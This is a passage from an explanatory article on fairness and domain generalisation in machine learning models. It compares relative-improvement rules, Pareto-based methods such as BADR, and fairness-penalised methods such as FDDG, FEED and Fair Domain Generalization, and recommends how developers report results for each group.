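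Part of this imbalance comes from using a single input. With all four inputs, non-white workers in North Dakota had about three times as much room for improvement as white workers, down from ten times with one input. The experiments used linear models and no unseen domain, so they illustrate how the rules differ but don't show how well the relative rule would work with image networks at a new hospital. Han and colleagues say their theoretical guarantees might not hold for very large networks.

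One of those guarantees is that no group does worse than under the baseline, as long as the baseline is among the available models. When the baseline is guesswork, this ensures only that the model serves each group at least as well as guessing would. Han and colleagues advise against choosing a baseline that already balances the groups, such as a model from ordinary training on pooled data, because the possible improvement would no longer measure how informative the inputs are. The rule could therefore select a model that serves one group worse than the hospital's current model.

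A more serious objection is that the rule accepts unequal ceilings. In the example above, a model with accuracies of 95% and 75% would have a perfect score for both groups despite its 20-point gap. That seems acceptable if no better information exists, but not if older patients' ceiling is low because the hospital uses unsuitable scans. If better scans could raise that ceiling to 90%, the narrow-gap model's relative improvement for older patients would fall from 88% to 55%. A hospital that uses this rule should ask what accuracy it could reach with better inputs at a reasonable cost.

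### Fairness penalties that fall short of the frontier

Penalising unfairness during training can produce a model that another available model beats for every group. With the gap penalty, for example, the training objective rewards lower accuracy for the better-served group when $k$ exceeds one half, so the resulting model may be well inside the Pareto frontier.

The employment models in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* also fell short of the frontier. They used a penalty to encourage individual fairness, which roughly means treating similar people alike.

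The paper's remedy, called BADR, works on two levels. The lower level trains a model to minimise a weighted sum of the groups' losses,

$$\min_w \sum_a \lambda_a F_a(w),$$

where $F_a(w)$ is the loss of group $a$ and the weights $\lambda_a$ are non-negative and add up to one. The upper level adjusts the weights to make the resulting model as fair as possible by whatever measure the developer has chosen. Under mild conditions, every model that the lower level produces is on the frontier, so a developer can pursue fairness without unnecessary harm. The paper reports better scores on the chosen fairness measure than minimax fairness or balanced sampling gives, with no loss of accuracy on test data.

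A hospital can apply the same idea to finished models by discarding any model that performs worse for every group than another available model, then choosing the one with the smallest gap from the rest. If only the old and wide-gap models are available, the hospital would choose the wide-gap one. If the narrow-gap model is also available, it would choose that one. The levelling-down objection therefore doesn't apply in either case.

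The protection is limited, though. A model with accuracies of 67% and 66.5% would pass the first step alongside the wide-gap model because it is half a point better for older patients. It would then be chosen for its smaller gap, even though it is 25 points worse for younger patients. BADR's guarantee also applies to losses on the training data, and a model on the frontier there may no longer be on it at a new hospital.

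### Adding a fairness term to domain generalisation

Several methods try to produce the equivalent of the narrow-gap model by training for fairness and generalisation together. *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces one of them, FDDG, also called FEDORA. It separates each example into its meaning, its style and features related to a sensitive attribute such as race, then creates artificial examples with the same meaning but random style and sensitive features. Training minimises prediction errors plus two penalties, one for predictions that differ between the original and artificial versions and one for flagging the groups at different rates. The weight of each penalty increases during training while that penalty exceeds a set tolerance.

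Demographic parity means flagging every group at the same rate, which is a poor aim for diagnosis. If 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones are sick, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 15 percentage points.

*FEED* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses similar penalties but trains the model to adapt quickly. It learns a starting point that developers then adjust with a few examples from the new domain. This gives it an advantage over methods that use no data from that domain, but a hospital would need some of its own data to use it.

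Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization*, aim for equalised odds instead, which allows groups with different rates of disease to have different rates of positive results. They minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\mathrm{dCor}(Z_G,Z\mid Y,D)+\gamma\,\mathrm{dCor}(Z_D,Z\mid Y).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss, $Z$ is the features that the main model uses, $Y$ is the label and $D$ is the training domain. $Z_G$ and $Z_D$ are features from separate networks trained to recognise the group and the domain. Distance correlation (dCor) measures how strongly two sets of features are related, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among examples with the same label, the second term discourages features that reveal a person's group, and the third discourages features that reveal the domain.

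Lian and colleagues derive this objective from upper bounds on error and unfairness in the unseen domain. Each bound contains a term for how far that domain differs from the training data. No training method can reduce that term, so a low value of the objective in training doesn't guarantee a fair model in a very different domain.

The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains, followed by the gap in true positive rates in percentage points. The top three rows show results from Lian and colleagues, with CORAL as the plain method. The other rows show results from Jiang and colleagues, with Group DRO as the plain method. The last column gives each paper's own method.

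| Task | Ordinary training | Plain method | FDDG | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 82.8%, 10.5 | 87.6%, 14.5 | 85.7%, 8.1 | 88.7%, 3.1 |
| Facial expression | 62.8%, 10.1 | 67.3%, 14.5 | 65.8%, 5.9 | 68.9%, 4.3 |
| Toxic comments | 82.4%, 11.1 | 83.1%, 13.2 | 84.4%, 6.1 | 86.3%, 3.7 |
| Weapons in police stops | 62.0%, 5.9 | 62.3%, 7.0 | 62.1%, 7.3 | 62.5%, 2.2 |
| Indoor or outdoor photos | 87.9%, 0.4 | 80.6%, 0.2 | 89.0%, 0.1 | 89.3%, 0.1 |

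Lian and colleagues tested five plain domain generalisation methods: CORAL, DANN, two other existing methods and a version of their own method without the fairness term. All five raised average accuracy on all three tasks, but the gap in true positive rates widened in 14 of these 15 cases. This is some of the clearest evidence that a method can raise average accuracy while widening a gap. It doesn't show that every group gained, because the main results don't give each group's accuracy.

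Adding the fairness term to the paper's own method lowered average accuracy by only about one point and reduced the gap from more than 11 points to less than 4.5 on every task. If this holds elsewhere, developers will often be able to avoid most of the conflict by training a better model.

However, the comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. Lian and colleagues tried 100 values of $\lambda$ and seem to have used results on the test domain to pick the best balance of accuracy and fairness, while each plain method had a single setting. They rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1 across the available models, then chose the model closest to the ideal of top accuracy and no unfairness. This rule would select the narrow-gap model from the hospital's three. If only the old and wide-gap models were available, it would always produce a tie, because each is best on one measure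 and worst on the other.

FDDG narrowed the gap on all three of Lian and colleagues' tasks, but in another study it widened the gap on New York police data, where the groups were Black and non-Black pedestrians and the domains were the city's boroughs. On the same data, group DRO had slightly higher average accuracy than ordinary training, but also wider gaps on all three of the study's fairness measures.

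FEED had the highest average accuracy in both of the bottom rows, but it was less accurate than ordinary training in some domains. Its accuracy on photographs from before 2000 was 84.0%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training, and it also did worse in Brooklyn and Manhattan. On both datasets, FEED's worst-domain accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training.

In their main results, Lian and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues report average accuracy and gaps, but not worst-group accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' two fairness measures also only compare groups with each other. A hospital that uses the worst-group criterion therefore can't tell from these results which method to choose. Accuracy is unlikely to have fallen for every group where the average rose by several points, but the gaps could still have narrowed partly because the better-served groups lost accuracy.

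### What developers should report

The most useful thing a developer can publish is each group's accuracy before and after the change, on the same test cases and separately for each unseen domain. Readers can then apply whichever rule they think is right. The developer should also report, for each group, how many of the old model's errors the new model corrected and how many new errors it made.

Group sizes matter too. Narla (2026) found this in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* after adjusting decision thresholds on data from seven sources. On COMPAS, the Florida data on reoffending, one model appeared to have a 100-percentage-point gap in error rates, but the test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap was 29.6 points. Developers should report results for small groups separately,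 with margins of error, rather than leave them out.

Developers should report more than one measure of the gap, together with the rates behind it. In Narla's data on personal loans, a model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Adjusting the thresholds brought the ratio almost exactly to one by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% of borrowers in every income group, although only 20% actually defaulted. Part of that rise came from a separate change in the weight given to different mistakes when setting the thresholds. Anyone who saw only the ratio would miss both the rise and this change.

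A report should also include the gap before any fairness adjustment, because an adjustment can widen a gap that was small to begin with. Narla's adjustment narrowed the gap between groups in how often the model flagged them in 9 of 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 5. Some failures came from choosing thresholds on the model's training data. For one model of students' grades, the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points with thresholds chosen on the training data, but shrank to 0.7 with thresholds chosen on separate data.

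Finally, developers should list the alternatives they tried, with results by group for each, and say how they chose between them. The narrow-gap model shows that older patients can be helped without the wider gap. Readers would miss this if the report compared only the old and wide-gap models. Developers who never looked for a narrow-gap model should say so.

The more models a developer compares, the less readers can trust the winner's figures. Suppose a developer tests 20 models on 200 older patients, and each model's true accuracy for that group is 70%. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the best model would score about 76% on average through luck alone. Models usually share many mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but the developer should still choose the selection rule in advance and test the chosen model on new patients.
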